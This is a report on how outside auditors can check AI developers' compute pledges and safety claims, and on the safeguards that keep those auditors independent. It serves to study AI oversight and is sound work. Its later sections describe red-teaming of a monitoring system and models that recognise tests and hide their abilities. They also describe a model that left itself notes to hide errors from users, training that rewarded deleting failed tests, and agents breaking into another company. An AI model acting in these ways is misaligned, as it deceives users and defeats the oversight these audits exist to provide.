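# Independence safeguards for third-party audits of AI developers' compute and safety claims

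## What is an independent audit of an AI developer?

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outside party uses information that the public cannot see to check whether the developer's claims are true or whether its practices meet a standard. The developers here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Compute is the work that AI chips do, which engineers count in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). A compute claim is a developer's statement about how much compute it used or for what purpose. A safety claim is a statement about a model's risks or safeguards, or about the developer's compliance with its own safety policy.

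Developers already publish a fair amount about safety, usually in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely tell from this information under what conditions a company ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Much of the missing detail is confidential for defensible reasons, such as trade secrets and security, so publishing everything is unrealistic. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a model based on financial auditing, in which an outsider reads the confidential material and reports conclusions about it to everyone else.

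### Audits and their neighbours

People use "audit" loosely for several other activities, including evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. METR, a Californian research nonprofit, ran one on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, and METR's *Updates* list several more. An evaluation may be part of an audit, but it covers only the model. A test of a model's hacking skill will not show how many chips the company assigned to safety research, or whether managers followed their own rules when they approved the release.

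Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to expose flaws, as AFP explained in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In one such exercise, which METR published in October 2026, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If they had found none, OpenAI would have learned only that their attacks had failed.

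Certification ends in a pass or a fail against a standard. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, tests consumer products, and manufacturers pay for its mark because buyers may avoid goods without one. Internal audit is closer to an independent audit, but the company's own employees do it. A bank's internal auditors might check whether its traders stayed within their limits and report to the board. Jonas Schuett argued for the same arrangement in AI in a 2024 paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors may see more than any outsider will, but the public has to rely on the company's account of what they found.

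METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage is an example of an audit proper, because METR judged a case that Anthropic had made. According to METR (2025), the evidence included capability tests, observations of deployed models and information about safeguards, and much of it, but not all, appeared in the public version of Anthropic's report. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but they hold that auditing in the full sense they intend did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

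### Who does the work

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR and Redwood Research study the risks of AI systems that act on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, the nonprofit lab Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Consulting firms joined in September 2026, when Anthropic engaged Accenture and its AI business, Faculty. Accounting firms have related experience. They already examine technology companies' security controls, and they routinely trace a reported total back to the entries behind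 it, which is roughly what checking a compute claim requires.

Most of these organisations have worked from outside the developer, often through the same interface that customers use. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged such access in September 2026. Six METR employees then received desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that analyses what happens inside models. Apollo will keep a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

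Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest flaw is probably that banks do not choose their examiners. Some embedded teams also do work other than auditing. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug models during training, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for that work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That description fits a consultant better than an auditor, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

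### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing has the most developed concept of independence. In the United States, Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2021) requires auditors of listed companies to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". Independence in fact means that the audited party has not biased the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to think it had.

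The SEC combines both in one test. It will not recognise an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if "a reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would conclude so. Because this investor knows the facts, a baseless rumour cannot disqualify an accountant, but disqualification does not require proof of actual bias either. The SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, or has auditors check their own work, act as the client's managers or employees, or advocate for the client. It has since amended its more detailed rules on particular relationships but left the general standard unchanged, as the Center for Audit Quality (2021), which represents audit firms, noted.

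An embedded evaluator with a staff badge raises the question of whether the evaluator is acting as an employee of the developer. Working on the premises does not necessarily make the evaluator one, because the SEC is concerned with auditors who do the client's job. A firm that helped debug a training run and later audited the same run would have a serious independence problem, because it would be checking its own work.

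An audit is of little use unless the auditor appears independent. The SEC observed that investors who doubt an auditor's independence "will derive little confidence from the auditor's opinion". Readers of an AI audit are in the same position, because they cannot inspect the confidential evidence themselves and must rely on the auditor.

The economist Linda DeAngelo supplied a way to think about what independence contributes. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. In symbols:

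P(found and reported) = P(found) × P(reported, given that it was found)

An auditor needs skill, time and access to find a breach, and independence to report it. The chance that a breach is reported is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of reporting it once found, so a high chance of one cannot make up for a very low chance of the other. For example, an auditor who finds 90 per cent of breaches but reports only half of those reports 45 per cent of all breaches, while one who finds half and reports every one reports 50 per cent. DeAngelo meant these chances as the market assesses them, so appearance is part of her definition.

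A measure of AI audit quality must also include the chance that the developer allows a finding to be published. Some outside evaluators need the developer's approval before they publish, so a breach can appear in the auditor's draft but never become public. If an honest auditor finds four in five breaches and writes up all of them, but the developer approves only half of those passages, the public learns of two in five.

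An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. METR may be independent in fact, though its appearance of independence is doubtful. It takes no payment from AI companies, but by its own disclosures, which NPR reported, it shares a research centre with some of their staff, some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees, and its free access to models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned its independence. Yet when METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI systems automating AI research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Such a harsh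 review is not what one would expect from a captured auditor, though a single review does not prove that METR's judgement is unbiased in general.

Conversely, suppose that the leader of an audit team owns no shares in the developer, has no friends there and has never worked for it, but privately hopes that it will hire her next year. No declaration of interests would show this, and the reasonable investor would consider her independent. Yet she may word a criticism more mildly than she should, perhaps without noticing. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between audit work and industry, which would at least reduce this temptation.

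### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer states that it used a tenth of its compute for safety research last year, and that its monitoring software catches AI agents that misbehave inside the company. If it agrees to an audit of both claims, it can influence the result at every step without lying.

An independent audit of an AI developer begins with the choice of auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI both select their own reviewers, and nothing obliges a developer that does so to choose the most rigorous candidate. It may prefer one that proposes gentle tests or hopes to sell it other services. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when it became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A reasonable investor would want to know about that relationship, though it isn't evidence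 that Accenture will be lenient.

A developer can also influence an audit through its date. With a month's warning, it can shift chips to safety projects for the weeks that the auditor will sample, so the logs from those weeks will be accurate but won't represent its usual compute use. It can also leave the auditor too little time. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release and received four. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. The voluntary standard it follows describes at least 20 business days as often necessary.

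If an auditor works on the developer's premises and computers, the company may be able to see which files the auditor opens and prepare for the next question. Working alongside staff can also make an auditor less willing to criticise them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes how auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the setup a recipe for "cultural capture".

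A developer can give auditors genuine records and still steer the audit by choosing which ones to hand over or by sending far too many. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none, and that access to people matters most. The developer can limit that access too. Apollo's staff at OpenAI must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An employee with damaging information might reasonably decide not to go through that process.

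The developer usually comments on a draft of the auditor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to do this because auditors make factual errors, but a developer can also use the comments to argue that a "serious gap" is really an "area for improvement". The wording of the question the auditor is hired to answer matters at least as much. If the contract covers only whether the software catches ten listed kinds of misbehaviour, the auditor may honestly answer yes while agents misbehave in an eleventh way.

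A developer may also influence the audit report by asking for a delay until after a product launch, removing passages on grounds of confidentiality, or withholding permission to publish. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Under its eventual terms with METR, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can make only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

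### The five safeguards

Five safeguards each remove one way the developer could influence the audit. The developer does not control the timing, so it cannot arrange its records for the audit or limit the work to a few days. The auditor works in a place where the company can neither watch the inquiry nor gradually absorb the people conducting it. The terms of access entitle the auditor to choose which records to read and which employees to question. A fixed publication schedule sets report dates in advance, and neither side can move them to suit the findings. With a pre-committed release, the developer makes a binding promise to publish before anyone knows the findings.

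In DeAngelo's terms, timing and access mainly raise the chance that the auditor finds a breach, while the schedule and the promise of release raise the chance that the public hears about it. Where the audit takes place affects both, since an auditor who has grown fond of the staff may look less hard and write more kindly. No safeguard specifically covers negotiation over the draft, but a developer that can neither postpone nor suppress the report has less leverage.

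None of the five determines who picks the auditor or who pays. An auditor afraid of losing the next engagement could arrive unannounced, read everything, publish on schedule and still soften its findings.

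## Which claims about compute and safety can an outsider check?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Jeremy Kahn, Fortune, 2024) then reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI did not comment at the time. It later said the pledge was to safety work across the company, not to a single team. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in 2026 put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

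No audit has settled the dispute, and it is hard to see how one could have, because even an auditor with all of OpenAI's logs would have had to guess what the company had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent in each, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and nearly all of the rest in the fourth.

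### How much compute was the pledge worth?

OpenAI tied the promise to the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its compute has grown greatly since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of each year, based largely on the company's own disclosures of how much electrical power its computing fleet uses. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work as a mixed fleet. By this measure, OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, roughly a 17-fold increase in two years.

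A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 fleet is 20,600 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had set those aside and never added to them, they would have made up about 1.2 per cent of its fleet of 1,743,000 two years later.

| What OpenAI might have meant | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, every year | 20,600 (20%) | 20,600 (5.3%) | 20,600 (1.2%) |
| A twentieth of the 2023 fleet, every year | 5,150 (5%) | 5,150 (1.3%) | 5,150 (0.3%) |
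| A fifth of the current fleet, every year | 20,600 (20%) | 77,200 (20%) | 348,600 (20%) |

Anyone who heard only that OpenAI had promised "20% of its compute" to safety could easily have expected a fifth of the company's current fleet, though OpenAI's wording rules that out. By the end of 2025, a fifth of the current fleet would have been 17 times as many chips as a fifth of the 2023 fleet.

These figures use the fleet at the end of 2023 as a stand-in for what OpenAI had secured by July. Its working fleet was presumably smaller in July, but "secured" may also include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. If so, an auditor would need to read the contracts as well as the logs. If those contracts brought the total to three times 103,000, a fifth would be 61,800 H100-equivalents, or 3.5 per cent of the fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain.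 Its 90 per cent interval for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so even if the 2023 figure is exactly right, a fifth of it could be from 0.9 to 1.6 per cent of the 2025 fleet.

The 1.2 per cent falls within the New Yorker's 1 to 2 per cent, but this does not show that OpenAI kept its word, because the team was gone by May 2024. If the fleet grew at a steady rate that year, it had about 170,000 H100-equivalents by then. A fixed 20,600 H100-equivalents would have been 12 per cent of that, and a fixed 5,150 about 3 per cent. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time, the team received less than either amount.

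The shortfall would be excusable only if the schedule left nearly all the compute to the fourth year. The four years run until July 2027, so in 2024 OpenAI could have truthfully told an auditor that it still had three years to supply the rest.

### What a compute claim has to specify

Outsiders can check a claim about a percentage of compute only if the developer says what total it is a percentage of. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference (running finished models for users). The 20,600 chips that make up 1.2 per cent of the whole fleet would therefore be about 2.4 per cent of the research half. Both percentages are correct, but a company would prefer to publish the larger one.

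Whether a share of compute is measured in chips or computing power also matters, as the New Yorker's remark about the oldest hardware suggests. If half the chips in a fleet of 100 are old and the other half are three times as fast, a safety team that gets 20 of the old ones has a fifth of the chips but only a tenth of the computing power.

The claim also needs a period, preferably a whole year, so that the company cannot report only its best week.

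The hardest thing to specify is what counts as safety work. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 chip-hours, a developer uses 20 for research into controlling future models, 60 for software that monitors its products for misuse, and 120 for training that makes its models refuse dangerous requests but also follow instructions better. Its safety share is 2, 8 or 20 per cent depending on whether it counts only the first category, the first two or all three, and each figure is consistent with the logs. OpenAI's reply that the pledge covered the whole company makes this problem worse, because a single team at least has a budget that an auditor could check. According to Tech Brew, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but "safety-adjacent" is too vague to be of much use to an auditor.

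Monitoring a product is safety work in the sense that it prevents harm. But a company would have to do much of it anyway to keep the product on sale, and the amount needed rises with the number of users. If monitoring counts towards a 20 per cent safety pledge, a developer could come closer to meeting the pledge just by gaining users. It would be better to report monitoring separately and let readers decide whether to count it.

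OpenAI could have made a promise that an auditor could check, such as 180 million H100-hours in each of four named years, for projects on a list that the auditor may inspect. That is about what a fifth of the 2023 fleet would provide if it ran all year (20,600 × 8,760 hours). This promise would have required no more compute than one plausible reading of the original, and it would have left much less to argue about.

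### How an auditor counts compute

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a procedure that they call a compute provisioning audit. They designed it for the US agency that enforces export controls, which may one day want to know how much computing a cloud company has sold to a foreign customer. The cloud company first collects its records of which chips it allocated to whom, together with its bills. It then calculates each customer's compute:

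compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use

A chip's peak speed is the most arithmetic it can do in a second. Real workloads never reach it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves. The company adds up each customer's jobs, compares the total with the hours it billed, and reports the results twice a year.

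Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about right for an H100, running for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The number of chips and the running time are easy to document, but utilisation often isn't. If a company hasn't measured it directly, Avellar and Grunewald would let the company assume a default value or infer one from the chips' power use. Any error in utilisation causes a proportional error in the compute estimate. If the chips in this example really ran at 25 per cent, they did only 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a report based on 40 per cent overstates the work by 60 per cent.

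Such an error could easily favour a safety claim. Engineers tune a large training run for speed, whereas a safety team may run hundreds of small experiments that use the chips inefficiently. If the developer applies the same default efficiency value to both, it overstates the safety team's share of compute.

For most pledges, the simplest remedy is to count chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, and leave out utilisation. The example comes to 10,000 chips × 720 hours, or 7.2 million chip-hours, however much work the chips did. But this method also counts, in full, chips that a developer reserves for its safety team and then leaves idle. The auditor should therefore check the power readings too, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones.

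### Bills, labels and hidden chips

To use this method inside a developer, an auditor would treat projects or teams as the customers, which weakens the check. A cloud company knows how many chips OpenAI rented because it bills OpenAI for them, but it does not necessarily know which OpenAI team used them. Its records can confirm the total, but the auditor depends on labels that the developer's own staff attached to their computing jobs to determine how much went to safety.

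An auditor can still check the total by comparing the hours logged for all jobs with the hours on the providers' bills, ideally obtained directly from the providers, and asking the developer to explain any difference. Suppose a developer reports that 200 million of its 1,000 million chip-hours, or 20 per cent, went to safety work. If the providers billed for another 250 million hours that appear in no log, the true share is at most 16 per cent, unless some of the unlogged work also concerned safety.

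Comparing outside bills with the logs works for OpenAI and Anthropic because, according to Epoch AI, they rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that belong to their parent companies, so there may be no outside bill to compare. Epoch AI is also unsure how much of Google's fleet DeepMind uses, and its 90 per cent interval for the end of 2025 is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

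Checking the labels means working out what kind of job a group of chips was running, which is called workload classification. Power draw and network traffic may help distinguish training a model from serving one to customers, but they will not distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, since both may involve training a model, often a similar one. To tell those apart, someone has to read the code and ask the researchers what the experiment was for.

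The auditor does not need to check every job. Suppose she draws a random sample of 300 jobs labelled "safety", with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and finds that 30 had nothing to do with safety. She can estimate that about 10 per cent of the compute labelled "safety" was mislabelled, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. A claimed safety share of 20 per cent would then fall to about 18 per cent. Financial auditors routinely use this kind of sampling, and it can also be used for AI compute.

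An auditor who suspects that a log is fabricated can recompute part of the job. The developer hands over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from two points in a training run, and the auditor repeats the computation between those points on a machine she trusts. If she gets roughly the same model, the training probably happened as described. An exact match is unlikely because small rounding differences accumulate. The method also takes a lot of computing. Repeating 1 per cent of the 30-day example would occupy 100 chips of the same type for the full 30 days. It also would not reveal whether the developer owned chips it had not disclosed.

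Finding undeclared chips generally requires a visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replica servers with labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people who meet them and test whether the equipment runs. An auditor who only counts servers hasn't ruled out a similar trick, although a leading AI developer would have far more to lose from one than a smuggler would.

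Several researchers have studied a harder case, in which the inspected party is a state that may be cheating on a treaty. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the technologies have not been built or tested against a determined cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because they think inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology.

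When a developer has agreed to an audit, auditors can compare bills with logs, sample jobs and visit data centres without any new technology, though they need permission and staff time. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as established and highly effective. They rate compute provisioning audits as novel and moderately effective, though feasible within about a year. Researchers are still developing tamper-proof reporting by chips, automatic classification of workloads that a developer has tried to disguise, and routine recomputation of large training runs.

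### Claims to have slowed down

A developer that says it has slowed its work on more capable models, or moved resources from that work to safety, is also making a claim about compute. Such claims are harder to check than a pledge to use a certain amount of compute on safety. An auditor can confirm that a company used 180 million chip-hours on safety by finding those hours, but to confirm that it stopped a line of research, she has to account for every chip the company has, because the research could have continued under another name or on other hardware.

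The auditor also needs a baseline. Suppose a developer's fleet quadruples in a year from 100 units to 400, while the share it uses to make models more capable falls from 80 per cent to 60. The company can say that it has shifted its priorities towards safety, and in a sense it has, but it has also tripled the compute it uses to make models more capable, from 80 units to 240. A claim to have "slowed" might refer to the share, the absolute amount or the amount compared with an earlier plan, and the auditor can't test it until the developer says which.

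Even complete accounts of compute use would not show how fast the research was going, since a good idea can reduce the compute needed for the same result to a tenth. The accounts would also have to include inference, because if AI agents write the code and run the experiments, part of the research is done by running finished models, and an audit of training runs alone would miss it.

### What would show that a safety claim is false?

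Some safety claims are about past events. A developer may say that it ran a certain test before releasing a model, or that a named executive approved the release after seeing the results. An auditor can check these claims against dated records and reach a firm answer.

Other claims concern rates. An auditor can test the claim that a developer's monitoring software "catches at least 90 per cent of the attacks in this set", but the claim that it "catches AI agents that misbehave" is too vague to test. If the auditor stages 100 such attacks and the software catches 96, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 90 and 99 per cent. The software could still fail in use, because real misbehaviour may look nothing like the staged attacks.

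The most important claims are about what a model would do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Auditors and developers seem to agree that the first step is to write the claim down. In May 2026 OpenAI argued that the most useful evaluation reports state which claim the test is meant to examine. On 30 September 2026 Apollo Research published a framework for embedded evaluations that centres on specific claims and public reports. The next day it set out four claims that, in its view, every safety case about scheming must make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model is scheming if it covertly works against its developers' intentions.

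Those four claims became the plan for Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. In substance, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, they are:

1. Nothing in a model's training gave it a reason to engage in subversion, that is, to undermine its developers' controls.
2. Rigorous tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke such behaviour, fail to bring it out.
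3. No model has tried it while working inside the company.
4. If a model did plan subversion, the developer could detect the reasoning that led to it.

An auditor could refute the claim about training by finding exercises in which the model earned a higher score for cheating and concealing it than for honest work. For example, a programming task might reward the model for passing every test without penalising it for secretly deleting the tests it failed. The evidence would be in the training records. Apollo Research calls an inspection of these records a training-run assessment, which can cover copies of the model saved during training, transcripts of its attempts, the tasks, the scoring and the developer's response to warning signs. OpenAI has reported one such sign. During training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from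 users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This does not prove that the scoring encouraged the behaviour, but an auditor could start by investigating whether it did.

Of the four, this claim is probably the closest to provable, because the training records are finite and the developer has them. A search that finds nothing still supports the claim without proving it, because nobody can read all the records and a model may learn to deceive from the combined effect of many tasks, none of which rewards deception on its own.

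The claim about evaluations fails if a competent tester gets the model to undermine its controls and can repeat the result. When no tester succeeds, the result is informative only if the tests would have caught a model inclined to subversion. Apollo Research points out that a model capable of deception that can tell when it is being tested may behave well in the tests and differently afterwards.

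A clean test result can be much weaker evidence when models recognise the tests. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is inclined to subversion, and that the tests would expose four in five such models and never flag any others. A clean result should lower her estimate to about 2 per cent (0.02 ÷ 0.92). If models often recognise the tests, so that the tests expose only one in five, the same result should lower it only to about 8 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.98).

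Redwood Research made a similar criticism of a report on Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. The report relied partly on evidence that the model was not capable enough to evade monitoring. Redwood's reviewer thought this evidence fairly weak, because the model plausibly often detected that it was being tested and might have hidden its abilities or simply not shown them in full. The reviewer still agreed with the report's overall conclusion, but largely because of their prior beliefs, so the evaluation itself contributed rather little.

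One confirmed attempt is enough to refute the claim about internal use, but the claim is harder to confirm. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. (When a random sample of n contains no cases, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n.) Across 10 million sessions, there could therefore be 3,000 attempts, even if the readers overlooked none in the sample.

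Outside auditors would probably overlook some problems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The three outside researchers who investigated spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or lacked key details.

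A clean record of internal use is therefore only as reliable as the monitoring behind it, so Apollo also has to examine whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers scan that text for signs of bad intentions. An auditor can test the scanning by deliberately training a model to subvert its controls, then seeing whether the monitors notice. A model that subverted its controls without leaving a trace in its written reasoning, or left one that the monitors could not pick up, would refute the claim that subversive reasoning is detectable. METR and Redwood found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, which suggests that the monitors need work but doesn't refute the claim. No number of successful detections can prove it, because they don't rule out subversive reasoning that has gone unnoticed.

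So evidence can refute each of the four claims but cannot prove any of them. The same is true of most scientific hypotheses, so this is not a flaw in the design, but "Apollo found no evidence against the claim" does not mean "the claim is true".

The scope of a claim deserves as much attention as its wording. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Some limits are necessary because nobody can check a claim about every model at all times, but they also determine which incidents count. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If any of these was attempted subversion, OpenAI could not truthfully claim that its models had never attempted it. But the company could still make the claim about a particular model in a particular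 quarter, and Apollo could confirm that nothing contradicted it.

A claim-based audit may also miss dangers that nobody thought to make a claim about. If an agent deleted a customer's database through incompetence rather than subversion, all four claims could still be true. An open-ended search is therefore a useful complement. METR's planned assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run and, as Mother Jones noted, acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

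## When should an audit take place, and should the developer know in advance?

The timing of an audit involves four choices: whether it takes place before or after a decision such as a launch, whether the developer knows about it in advance, whether it covers a single day or a whole period, and how long the auditor has to do it. Getting one of these right doesn't make up for getting another wrong. For example, an auditor who arrives unannounced a month before a launch will still learn very little if she has to leave the same afternoon.

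Most choices about an audit's timing, length and notice affect the evidence rather than the auditor. Advance notice gives the developer time to fix or hide problems, conditions on a single day may be better than usual, and a short visit leaves most of the records unread. A deadline just before a launch also puts pressure on the auditor, because she knows how much an unwelcome finding would harm the company.

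### Before or after a launch

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories both before and after it approves a drug. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Drug Safety* (2024), preapproval inspections take place before a new drug goes on sale, surveillance inspections check factories whose drugs are already on the market, and for-cause inspections follow a complaint or other sign of trouble. AI developers could face all three, with an audit before each major release, routine audits at other times, and a special audit after an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in.

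Only an audit before release can stop a dangerous release, but it also puts the auditor under the most pressure. Suppose that each day of delay costs the developer $10 million. If the auditor asks for two more weeks to pursue a suspicion, the delay would cost $140 million, and the suspicion may be unfounded. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, expect companies to resist reviews that could hold up a release. They also set out what a company might do about a bad result, from delaying nothing to delaying certain actions until it complies with its own safety policy. If the company delays nothing, a review before release has little advantage over one afterwards.

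After a launch the auditor has no such deadline, and she can see how the model behaved with real users. For some claims this is the better time. For example, she can't check whether an executive read the test results before approving a release until the executive has approved it. But by then the model may already have caused harm.

An audit just before a public launch may also come too late. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so the first serious risk can arise months before the launch. Homewood and colleagues include training and internal deployment among the actions a company might delay, and an audit could take place before either one.

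### The arithmetic of surprise

Suppose that a breach is visible on one day in ten. Perhaps the developer switches off part of its monitoring software when its chips are busy. An auditor who turns up on one randomly chosen day has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the breach. If she makes several visits, each on a random day, the chance that at least one of them catches it is:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

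Here p is the share of days on which the breach is visible and n is the number of visits. If p is 0.1, four visits give a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of seeing the breach at least once, and twelve give a 72 per cent chance.

| Breach visible on | 1 visit | 4 visits | 12 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 10% of days | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 50% of days | 50% | 94% | more than 99% |

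These figures assume that the auditor notices the breach whenever she visits on a day it occurs. If she notices it only half the time, twelve visits give her a 46 per cent chance of catching the breach that occurs one day in ten.

A developer that knows the date of an audit in advance can hide a breach that day. If it does, the chance p that a visit detects the breach is zero, and increasing the number of visits from one to twelve doesn't help.

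The dates also have to be unpredictable. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, makes unannounced visits every 18 to 36 months, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). A hospital that has just had a visit can expect about a year and a half without another. An auditor of an AI developer could avoid this by drawing each date at random, so that a recent visit doesn't make another one soon any less likely.

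Even so, surprise visits are a poor way to find rare breaches. An auditor would need 299 visits to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a breach that is visible on one day in a hundred. If she can trust the records, reading a year of them would work much better.

### When notice does little harm

Advance notice undermines an audit if it gives the developer enough time to hide a breach. A company can move chips from one project to another in minutes, so an hour's warning is enough to spoil a check of how it is using them. A week is too short to build a missing safety team, though the company might be able to make it look as if it has one by borrowing staff from other teams and changing their job titles.

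A company's past conduct is harder to disguise than its present conduct, provided that it can't rewrite its records. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a piece of text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the developer sends the latest hash to the auditor every day. If someone later alters an entry, its hash and all later hashes change and no longer match the ones the auditor holds.

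With a log like this for the computing cluster, a developer with a year's warning of the audit still couldn't change past entries. It could still write a false entry or leave out a job, so the auditor would need to compare the log with the cloud providers' bills and examine a sample of jobs. The developer must also start the log before the period under audit, because fingerprints that begin in June can't be used to check records from March.

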